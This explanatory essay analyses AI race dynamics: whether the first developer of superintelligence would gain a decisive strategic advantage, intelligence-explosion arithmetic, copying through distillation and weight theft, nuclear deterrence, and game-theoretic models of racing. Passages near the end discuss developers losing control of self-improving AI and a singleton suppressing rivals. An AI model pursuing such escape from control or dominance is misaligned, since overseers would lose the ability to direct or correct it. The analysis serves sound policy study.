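# Race dynamics in AI development and the conditions for winner-take-all competition

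## What is an AI race, and what does winner-take-all mean?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or governments speed up their development of artificial intelligence because they expect rivals to reach a milestone first. That milestone is usually either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best people at nearly all of it. A race is winner-take-all when the first to finish gets nearly all the value and coming second is worth little. Developers who believe they are in such a race have a reason to hurry, and their haste puts others at risk. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list race dynamics among the factors that worsen every other AI risk, because they create pressure to release systems before adequate testing.

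### What separates a race from other rivalries

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines an actor as racing to AGI if its decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the goal of getting there faster than others. This definition is fairly strict, and companies often compete without meeting it. One way to apply it is to ask what a company would do if it learned that no rival could reach AGI for ten years. If it would keep the same pace because customers pay for better software, it is in an ordinary market. If it would slow down and test more, it was moving fast because of its rivals. Most AI companies probably have both motives, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each one matters.

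A race also needs a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that there is "no GDP race", since no level of national output ends the contest. Markets mostly have no finish line either, because this year's second-place firm can lead next year. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar distinction for governments in *The Manhattan Trap*. When they wrote, the dominant view in US politics was that America should keep a general technological advantage over China. A country can pursue such an advantage for decades without any project to build superintelligence.

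In an arms build-up, each side makes more of a weapon that both already understand. Each can count the other's missiles and respond by building more, and the side with fewer may still have enough to deter an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and measurements of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. More importantly, the contestants in an AI race are trying to build something that doesn't exist yet. Katzke and Futerman see a close likeness to arms races if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But the case for racing then requires superintelligence to resemble the first atomic bomb more than the thousandth, by suddenly shifting the balance of power.

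A patent race is a closer comparison, since its contestants also seek a discovery that only one can make first, but its prize is more clearly defined. A patent office or a court decides who won, the exclusive right covers one described invention for a limited time, and the losers can buy a licence or invent an alternative. Nobody awards a patent on general intelligence as such, so the winner of an AI race would have to create and defend its own advantage. Observers might not even agree on whether anyone had reached AGI. Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers think it has already arrived.

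### The contestants

The most visible contestants are the frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, but very few of those can pay for the computing that the largest models need. For this reason, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the race as a contest between two states.

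The states that host these companies, above all the United States and China, worry about security at least as much as profit. A government can fund a developer, regulate it, guard its secrets or block its exports. Katzke and Futerman think that only a well-resourced state that controls AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could develop superintelligence. They think the United States and its allies are best placed to do so and regard China as a possible competitor.

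Both depend on suppliers and investors. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so trouble there would slow nearly everyone. A chip designer such as Nvidia can sell to many contestants and gain from the race whoever wins. Better models attract investment, which pays for more and better hardware, which makes still better models possible. Investors can hedge against backing the wrong contestant by holding shares in several, but a state that fears defeat has no comparable way to protect itself.

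### How much the winner takes

Winner-take-all is the end point of a scale that measures how much more the winner gets than the loser. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If first place gets 55 and second gets 45, winning is worth 10 more than losing. With an 80/20 split the gap is 60, and with a winner-take-all split of 100/0 it is 100.

If one of them hurries, by working longer hours and testing less, its chance of finishing first rises by ten percentage points, at a cost of 3. The expected benefit is a tenth of the gap, which is 1, 6 or 10 depending on the split. After subtracting the cost, hurrying loses 2 in the first case, gains 3 in the second and gains 7 in the third, even though the total prize is the same in all three. A large market that supports several firms may therefore give less reason to race than a smaller one that supports only one.

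Roussel and colleagues model this scale as a "winner's advantage", *W*, which runs from 0 to 1. They set the value of winning safely at 1, and a contestant whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*. A 55/45 split therefore corresponds to a *W* of about 0.18, an 80/20 split to 0.75, and a 100/0 split to 1. *W* reflects money as well as hostility between the two sides, how far the benefits spill over to the loser, and how quickly victory turns into military strength.

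A state may fear an outcome even worse than a 100/0 split. A company that wins nothing in a new market still has its old business, but a country at the mercy of a rival can lose what it had before the race began. A lead large enough for its holder to overpower or dictate terms to all rivals together is called a *decisive strategic advantage*. The lead must hold against all of them together because a leader that could beat any single rival might still lose to a coalition. This is much harder to achieve than commercial dominance, since one company could collect nearly all the revenue from AI and still have no means of coercing anybody.

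The opposite condition is a *multipolar* one, in which several developers or states have comparable strength and none dominates. The term describes how strength is spread at a given moment, so a field can be multipolar during the race and still end with a single winner. Some people worry about that possibility and therefore take little comfort from today's crowded field.

### From Good to Bostrom

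The belief that the first machine of a certain kind might determine everything that follows is older than the AI industry. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, cites Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and might take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, described a mechanism for this in 1959 and named it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dated to 1965.

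Good argued that a machine far surpassing any person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that the better machine could design one better still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers often leave out this condition. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. That forecast was wrong, and his long-time assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

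This argument has no second contestant in it. Good asked what would follow from the first ultraintelligent machine, and left aside what would happen to somebody six months behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, sets out the core of his case with a formula:

dI/dt = O / R

Here *I* is a system's intelligence, *O* is the effort and skill going into improving it, and *R*, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how strongly it resists improvement. Once the system does much of the improving itself, *O* rises along with *I*. If *R* stays low, growth accelerates, and a follower who stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in intelligence. Bostrom thought the leading project would then be likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as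 enough to achieve "complete world domination". The critique argues, with some justification, that he never defines intelligence in a measurable way, so the equation gives the form of the argument but not the speed of growth.

A leader with such an advantage could forcibly stop every other AI programme, by threat or by military action, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes. This might produce what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) objects that none of this is certain, since the leader may never get far enough ahead and a superintelligent system would not necessarily want power over the world. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) contrasts the singleton with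 a multipolar scenario, in which something external, such as an international treaty, halts progress before anyone gains a decisive advantage. It also proposes a tighter definition of that advantage, as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by one's opponents, a standard that few real powers have ever come close to meeting.

Competition entered the formal literature a year before Bostrom's book, when *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first AI, each able to get ahead by skimping on safety. Much of the later theory of AI races builds on that short report, which uses the terms of game theory.

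### Two bakeries on a Sunday

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *payoff* is what a player gets from an outcome. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two bakeries on the same street are each deciding whether to open on Sundays. If both close, each makes £300 a week. If one opens alone, it draws away the other's customers and makes £400, while the other makes nothing. If both open, they share much the same customers as when both close, pay extra wages, and make £200 each.

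Each owner earns more by opening, whatever the neighbour does. Opening brings £400 instead of £300 if the neighbour closes, and £200 instead of nothing if the neighbour opens. So both open and make £200 each, though each would have made £300 if both had closed. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust doesn't help here, because an owner who was certain that the neighbour would close would still earn more by opening.

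Now raise the cost of Sunday wages by £150 for any bakery that opens.

| One owner's weekly profit | Both close | Opens alone | Closes alone | Both open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wages (prisoner's dilemma) | £300 | £400 | £0 | £200 |
| Sunday wages up by £150 (trust dilemma) | £300 | £250 | £0 | £50 |

An owner now does better by closing if the neighbour closes (£300 against £250), but still does better by opening if the neighbour opens (£50 against nothing). There are two equilibria, one with both shops closed and one with both open, and both owners prefer the first. This is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and opens only because it expects the other to. With these numbers, an owner should close if the neighbour is more likely than not to close. A believable promise to close could therefore persuade the other owner to close too,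 which it could not do at the old wages.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find the first pattern in the usual argument for racing to AGI, with racing in the place of opening. Katzke and Futerman argue that the second fits better, because the dangers of a race to superintelligence, like the higher wages here, make even racing alone unattractive. The theory alone can't settle which pattern fits, because it only shows which outcomes are stable once somebody has specified the payoffs. Where two outcomes are stable, it doesn't predict which one the players will end up in.

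### Prize, belief and action

People often confuse three questions about AI races: whether the prize is winner-take-all, whether the contestants believe it is, and whether they act on that belief.

Whether AI competition is winner-take-all, whether the contestants believe it is, and whether they act on that belief are separate questions. If superintelligence would give its first owner overwhelming power but governments dismissed the idea as science fiction, no state would race for that reason. A race could also start over a prize that several winners could share, because the contestants thought only one could have it. Roussel and colleagues make the general point that players base their decisions on the stakes they perceive, whatever the actual stakes. A contestant can also profess a belief in winner-take-all competition without acting on it, or spend enormous sums on AI for reasons unrelated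 to finishing first.

Each question needs its own evidence. Whether a first mover would dominate depends on factors such as how fast AI can improve itself and whether rivals could copy it or defend against it. The evidence for what people believe is what they say, preferably in private. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These remarks don't show that the advantage would be decisive or that the United States is racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which fits badly with Trump's slogan.

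## Would the first to build superintelligent AI take everything?

A decisive strategic advantage would turn a technical lead into power over everyone else. The argument that superintelligence would give its first owner such an advantage has five premises, and someone can accept most of them and still reject the conclusion:

1. AI speeds up AI research, and better AI speeds it up more.
2. The leader's capability gap therefore widens.
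3. Rivals can't copy, steal or catch up before the leader uses its lead.
4. The gap converts into enough military or economic power to overcome all rivals together, including those with nuclear weapons.
5. Rivals don't interfere first.

Researchers can measure some of this today, but the rest concerns machines nobody has built, so they can only check whether the steps of the argument are consistent.

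### AI that speeds up AI research

In Bostrom's formula, growth equals effort divided by resistance. Whether growth would accelerate once AI supplied the effort depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the work, its first doubling in ability takes twelve months, and every doubling lets it work twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling needs three times as much work, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so progress slows even though the AI keeps improving.

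Infinitely many doublings can't happen in practice, because chips, energy or ideas would run out first. The outcome depends on how far AI gets before then. The roboticist Hans Moravec published "simple equations" for a technological singularity in 1999, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, takes up the same subject.

Much of the recent case for a large acceleration comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its writers distinguish between feedback from AI improving software, improving chips and increasing chip production. Two of them, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think that without an agreement to slow down "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half gave at least even odds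 that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Who wins depends partly on the kind of feedback loop. A software loop needs no new factories, so it could run its course inside one developer's data centres within months. A loop that depends on new chip plants would take years and involve suppliers in several countries, giving rivals time to notice and respond. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that either would go very far, because good ideas become harder to find and a single bottleneck can hold up the rest. Rendall and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, count Thorstad's paper among the strongest against it.

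Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. AI "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large portions under close direction, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic worked from internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models do the rating, so 26% is a rough estimate from an interested party.

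The share of research that AI does is also different from how much it speeds research up. According to Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), AI has made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a job that hasn't been sped up limits the speed of the whole, which helps explain why the two figures can differ so much. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, no more than a tenth of the work could stay at its old pace, even if AI did the rest instantly. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Experiments also need chips and time, however clever the researcher.

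Outsiders can't check much of this. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure which was right.

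Even so, the trend is steep. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. So AI already speeds up AI research, but nobody has shown a tenfold speed-up, or that each gain will bring the next one sooner.

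### Forty months ahead, with four months to use them

Suppose the speed-up does reach ten times, and a rival is following the same path as the leader, four months behind. If an "ordinary month" is one month of progress at today's pace, and the leader is at zero on the day its AI makes research ten times faster, the rival is at −4 that day. The rival advances one ordinary month per calendar month until it reaches zero, and then it also speeds up tenfold.

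| Months since the leader's speed-up | Leader | Rival on the same path | Gap | Rival slowed to half pace | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | −3 | 13 | −3.5 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 | −3 | 23 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 | −2 | 42 |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| 12 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

After four months, the gap has grown from four months of progress at the ordinary pace to forty, and it stays there. This is the strongest point in the argument for dominance, because a rival that starts four months behind can end up with technology more than three years behind the leader's without having made any mistake.

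The leader is still only four calendar months ahead, though. Whatever it can do in month four, the rival can do in month eight. If the leader designs a weapon that works only against an enemy without it, it has four months to build the weapon and use it. Factories may not go ten times faster just because research does. If the weapon takes two years to build and both sides start as soon as they have the design, the leader gets it four months before the rival, just as it would have at today's pace. With a hundredfold speed-up, the leader would be ahead by 400 months of progress at today's pace, but the rival would still catch up to any given point four months later. And if progress then hit a ceiling, the rival would reach it four months after the leader and the gap would vanish.

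The last two columns show what happens if the leader can slow the rival, for example by cutting off its chips or damaging its data centres. Halving the rival's pace barely changes the gap at first, which is 42 instead of 40 after four months. But the rival takes eight months to reach the point where its own research speeds up, so the leader has twice as long to act. If the interference continues and the rival then speeds up only fivefold, the delay keeps growing, and the rival doesn't reach the leader's month-eight level until month 24. If the leader stopped the rival completely, it would have unlimited time to act.

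So the leader may only need an early advantage that slows its rivals, rather than one that defeats them within four months. It can then use the extra time to gain a bigger advantage. Dominance is considerably easier to imagine this way than through a single overwhelming blow. But the leader has to slow every serious rival, because any that escapes stays four months behind. It also has to start early, when it is only a little more capable than they are.

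### How far apart the contestants are

Several recent measurements of the gap are close to four months, and the gap between countries is even smaller. The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, finds that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" and that the two countries' models have traded the lead several times. One of its measures, the Arena score, rates models by people's votes between pairs of answers. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. By March 2026, China had nearly caught up.

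Other researchers compare the performance of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with that of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the national one. In July 2026, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, put the performance gap at just 3% in the first edition of its *State of Open Source AI*.

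The September edition, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives the gap in months rather than as a percentage. Mozilla used METR's measurements of the longest tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that models complete in half of attempts. It fitted one trend to closed models and another to open ones, then calculated how much later the open models reached the same task length. Epoch AI, a research organisation, made a similar comparison using an index that combines many tests. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer whose December 2026 figures appear in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, took the release date of each major open model and looked for the earlier closed model that had first matched its score.

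Two groups looked specifically at hacking skills, which matter more to a military contest than a general average does. The UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI reported its own estimate in October on its *Open-weight models* page.

| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
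| Epoch AI | General capability index | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| HeadTopics, on Raschka's figures | Fixed general index, at release | Roughly 2 to 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

All of these comparisons cover models that the public can use. A developer that kept its best model for its own research could be further ahead than they show. Someone who has a model may also be unable to run it at full strength. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, calls for 64 or more specialised chips, and the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top one.

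Trends over short periods also deserve some suspicion. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones in little more than a year. That is hard to believe, because open-model developers learn partly by imitating the models ahead of theirs.

Individual companies have even shorter leads. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's finding that the top place on its index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. A model typically stays there for about seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 stayed for about a year. A company might therefore win the race to superintelligence with several domestic competitors only weeks behind. The US government could still have a longer lead over China than any American company has over its closest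 domestic competitor, provided it could direct those companies as one.

These small gaps come from a period when AI sped up research by less than a factor of two, at least at the one company that has published an estimate. They are good evidence that rivals can keep pace under those conditions, but they don't rule out a large gap later. In the table above, a steady four-month delay produces a large gap as soon as the speed-up arrives.

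### Copying, distilling and stealing

Followers have some advantages. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier takes more resources than catching up to it. But AI might discover more efficient ways to train AI. These gains might not diminish in the same way, and a leader could keep them to itself.

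The follower can also learn directly from the leader's product. In *distillation*, the follower sends the leader's stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce them. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how the company disguised its requests.

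CyberScoop quotes the agencies as claiming that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. American developers had already made similar accusations. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. China's Ministry of Commerce denies that Chinese companies distilled American models, but also argues that distillation is widespread in both countries. The ministry was responding to claims about how Moonshot had built Kimi K3, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

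The American figures show that somebody copied on a very large scale, but not how much worse the Chinese models would be without the copying, which we would need to know to judge the real gap. If distillation explains most of the catching up, the gap is small partly because American companies sell access to their best models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a similar point from Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, who argues that distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation. A leader in an intelligence explosion could go further and release nothing. It would lose revenue, but its rivals would have no outputs to copy.

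Rivals could still try to steal the model. A trained model is stored as a set of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies them gets the results of the training without paying for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security on which only the top level withstands a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally at level two or three, and reaching four or five would take much longer than a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that rivals might always be able to catch up by theft, if they also have the skill to use and improve what they take.

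In the worked example, a rival that steals the leader's model in month three and gets it running in month four jumps from 0 to 30, which cuts the gap from 40 ordinary months to 10. This would badly damage the leader's hopes of dominance, but the leader would still be ahead. A stolen model goes out of date quickly during an explosion, since each month of delay puts the thief ten ordinary months further behind. The thief also needs chips to run the model. If AI systems do the research, a country that can run only a tenth as many of them has a much smaller research staff, even if each researcher is just as good. Better security, perhaps with AI's help, might also stop such thefts before they matter, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept, but nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will help attackers or defenders more.

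### From better AI to power over others

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to increase military strength drastically. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he predicts that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". The reasoning is that AI would automate most labour, speed up invention and growth, and so produce weapons that older armies couldn't resist.

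He compares those who have superintelligence with those who don't, but a race is more likely to end with one side having a better version than the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. Level 30 might well dominate level 15, but it wouldn't necessarily dominate level 29. Believers in a decisive advantage often seem to assume that reaching one particular level lets a side dominate everyone below it. If progress is more continuous than that, the first to reach a level would also need a long lead to dominate the others.

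Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe raise a different difficulty in *Engines of Power* (2023), a study of electricity and military strength. They treat AI as a *general-purpose technology*, one that improves many activities across an economy, as steam and electricity did. Such technologies change warfare broadly but slowly, and much of the effect is indirect. Electricity made armies stronger partly by making factories more productive, which required rewired plants, trained engineers and new ways of organising work. The state that gained most was the one with the industrial base to use the technology widely, which was not necessarily the one that invented it.

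If AI follows this pattern, a four-month lead in research gives little advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength depends largely on how many of the main weapons, such as drones, a state has, and that robotics has progressed so slowly that a sudden surge in manufacturing is doubtful. A state could trail in AI research and still use more AI in its factories and army than the leader. Katzke and Futerman similarly conclude that if AI falls short of superintelligence, other states could probably develop and spread it fast enough to keep rough military parity.

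Electricity spread slowly because people had to learn how to use it, redesign their workplaces and persuade one another that the change was worthwhile. Defenders of the dominance argument can reasonably reply that a superintelligent system could do much of the learning and redesigning itself, and that some of its products, especially cyberattacks, are software and need no factories. The history of electricity is therefore a better guide to AI that people use as a tool than to AI that runs companies on its own. But even if a system could design a factory in an afternoon, the factory would still take time to build, and most forms of military power require a lot of physical construction.

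### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence is the hardest test for the premise about power, because even a country that AI had made far richer than its rivals couldn't give orders to a state able to destroy its cities. Katzke and Futerman hold that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it removes a nuclear state's ability to threaten retaliation. They point out that the United States might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to lose a major city doing so.

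Rendall and colleagues describe ways AI might remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. It could find submarines and mobile missile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them first, or make possible a missile defence that stops every missile. Better military intelligence alone could remove much of the threat, since missiles on submarines and trucks survive mainly because the enemy doesn't know where they are.

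The attacker would need to be almost perfect. If a state has 20 hidden launchers and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Even at 99% per launcher, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real target, so it would be risking its cities on its own estimate of these odds. Missile defence could intercept missiles from a few surviving launchers, but it would also have to work the first time.

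James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that defenders could respond with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A state that suspects its launchers are visible can build decoys, move the launchers more often or add more of them. Some of these measures are cheap and need no advanced AI. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, by contrast, write that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". On that view, people are as poorly placed to judge whether decoys would work as gorillas are to work out how humans might beat them.

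The gorilla comparison is a fair reason not to be confident that nuclear deterrence would survive. But it gives a government that wants to dominate its rivals no reason to think that any specific plan would work in the time available. Anyone who relies on a decisive advantage has to believe that superintelligence would find a way past nuclear weapons, and nobody can currently describe a way that looks reliable.

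### Interference and loss of control

If a lead threatened their survival, rivals could sabotage the leader's data centres, attack them over the internet or bomb them before the leader built superintelligence. Some writers want to turn this threat into a deliberate system of deterrence, but it could keep the leader from dominating even without one. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, it kept the project secret, or its rivals believed they could still win. They find the first condition at odds with the assumption that states race because they understand the stakes, and the second implausible for so large a project. The third requires a close contest, which the state could not be sure of winning.

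Rivals therefore have most reason to attack a leader whose lead is long and obvious, and their best chance of success is early on. In the worked example, the gap one month into the speed-up is only 13 ordinary months, and the leader and the laggard can still use much the same methods against each other.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would strike. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, cyberattacks might fail, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

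The five premises leave out the need for control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a decisive advantage requires some person, company or government to stay in control of the AI that provides it. An intelligence explosion makes this harder, because AI systems would be building more capable AI systems faster than people could check them. The leader may end up with the most powerful AI in the world but be unable to direct it. Katzke and Futerman notice the same tension. Only a very rapid leap in AI capability would give the leader a decisive advantage, but the risk of losing control should also be highest during such a leap.

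### What has to hold together

A leader who fell short of a decisive advantage could still gain a great deal of money and influence, which would put the contest somewhere in the middle of the winner's-advantage scale. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version of the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. Because they doubt that the winner could dominate, they lower the 4 to a 3. Racing is then no longer always the better choice, since it gains nothing over restraint when the rival holds back. The numbers only illustrate an ordering, but they show that the case for racing can depend on a small difference in how much the winner takes.

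A full decisive advantage requires seven conditions. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, all seven would hold about one time in five. They aren't independent, so that figure is only a reminder of how quickly plausible steps multiply into an uncertain conclusion. A very fast intelligence explosion would make several of the conditions more likely at once, and would make continued control less likely:

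- AI takes over nearly all of AI research, including slow parts such as experiments and review.
- The acceleration lasts long enough to open a large gap before it reaches limits where followers can catch up.
- The leader prevents rivals from distilling or stealing its best models, or has so much more computing power that a copy doesn't let them keep up.
- The leader turns its gap into usable power before its rivals reach the same level, or slows all of them enough to gain the time it needs.
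- That power defeats nuclear retaliation with near certainty, and holds against a coalition.
- Rivals fail to notice the danger in time, choose not to attack, or attack without success.
- The leader stays in control of its own AI throughout.

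## How can expecting a rival to build start a race?

A government that works through those seven conditions may decide that superintelligence is a poor bet. It may still fund a programme because it fears what would happen if a rival tried to build superintelligence and succeeded. Two governments can end up racing this way even if neither would have started a programme for the potential gains alone.

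### Twenty to win, a hundred to lose

Suppose two states are each deciding whether to invest in a technology that may turn out to be impossible. Investing costs 10. If the technology is feasible, the state that gets it first gains 20 and the other loses 100. A state that invests alone wins, and if both invest, each wins half the time. If neither invests, nothing changes. The numbers are arbitrary, and they leave out any chance that the technology itself causes a catastrophe.

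Let *p* be the chance that the technology is feasible and *q* the chance that the rival invests. If the rival stays out, investing brings a gain of 20 whenever the technology works, which is worth 20*p*. If the rival invests, a state that stays out loses 100 whenever the technology works. A state that invests too has an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 100, which averages −40. That is 60 better than losing 100 for certain, so investing is now worth 60*p*. Only 10 of the 60 comes from the chance of winning the prize, and the other 50 comes from the chance of keeping it from the rival. Weighting the two cases by *q* gives the condition for investing to pay:

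*p*(20 + 40*q*) > 10

A state does better not to invest when *p* is below 1/6, even if its rival is certain to invest, and does better to invest when *p* is above 1/2, even if the rival is certain to stay out. Between those values, each state's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. At *p* = 0.25, the prize alone is worth 5, half the cost of investing, but a state will still invest if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. The table gives one state's average result at four levels of *p*.

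| Chance of feasibility (*p*) | Neither invests | It invests alone | It stays out alone | Both invest | Investing pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −8 | −10 | −14 | Never pays |
| 0.25 | 0 | −5 | −25 | −20 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0 | −2 | −40 | −26 | 12.5% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | −60 | −34 | Always pays |

In every row, both states do better if neither invests than if both do. At 0.25 they are in a trust dilemma, like the bakeries with the higher Sunday wages, and a believable promise to stay out can keep them both out. At 0.6 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the same promise would not keep them out, because each would gain by investing alone. An arrangement that rests on trust can therefore collapse just because the technology starts to look more feasible, even if neither state becomes more hostile.

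A strong enough fear of losing also reverses the usual effect of competition. If losing did no harm, the condition for investing would be *p*(20 − 10*q*) > 10, and a rival's entry would make investing less attractive because it halves the chance of winning. Firms often stay out of a market for this reason. In this example, a rival's entry encourages investment only if the harm from losing exceeds 20, the value of the prize. Convincing a government that defeat would be unbearable therefore makes it more likely to respond to a rival's programme by starting its own.

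### What each side thinks the other thinks

In the middle range, one state, A, has to judge whether the technology is feasible, what the other state, B, plans to do, and what B believes about A.

Feasibility doesn't depend on which country is building, so a discovery in one can change estimates in both. In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing becomes more attractive as states grow surer of what it would take to build superintelligence. The leader becomes confident that its lead will bring victory, and the laggard becomes desperate. With more uncertainty, neither can be sure that a sprint would succeed, and pausing is rational in more cases.

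B's plans depend on its own estimate of the chance that the technology is feasible, which may differ from A's. If B's estimate is 0.1, it will stay out however much it fears A. If it is 0.6, B will invest whatever A does. A therefore needs to know how optimistic B's scientists are as well as how hostile its leaders are.

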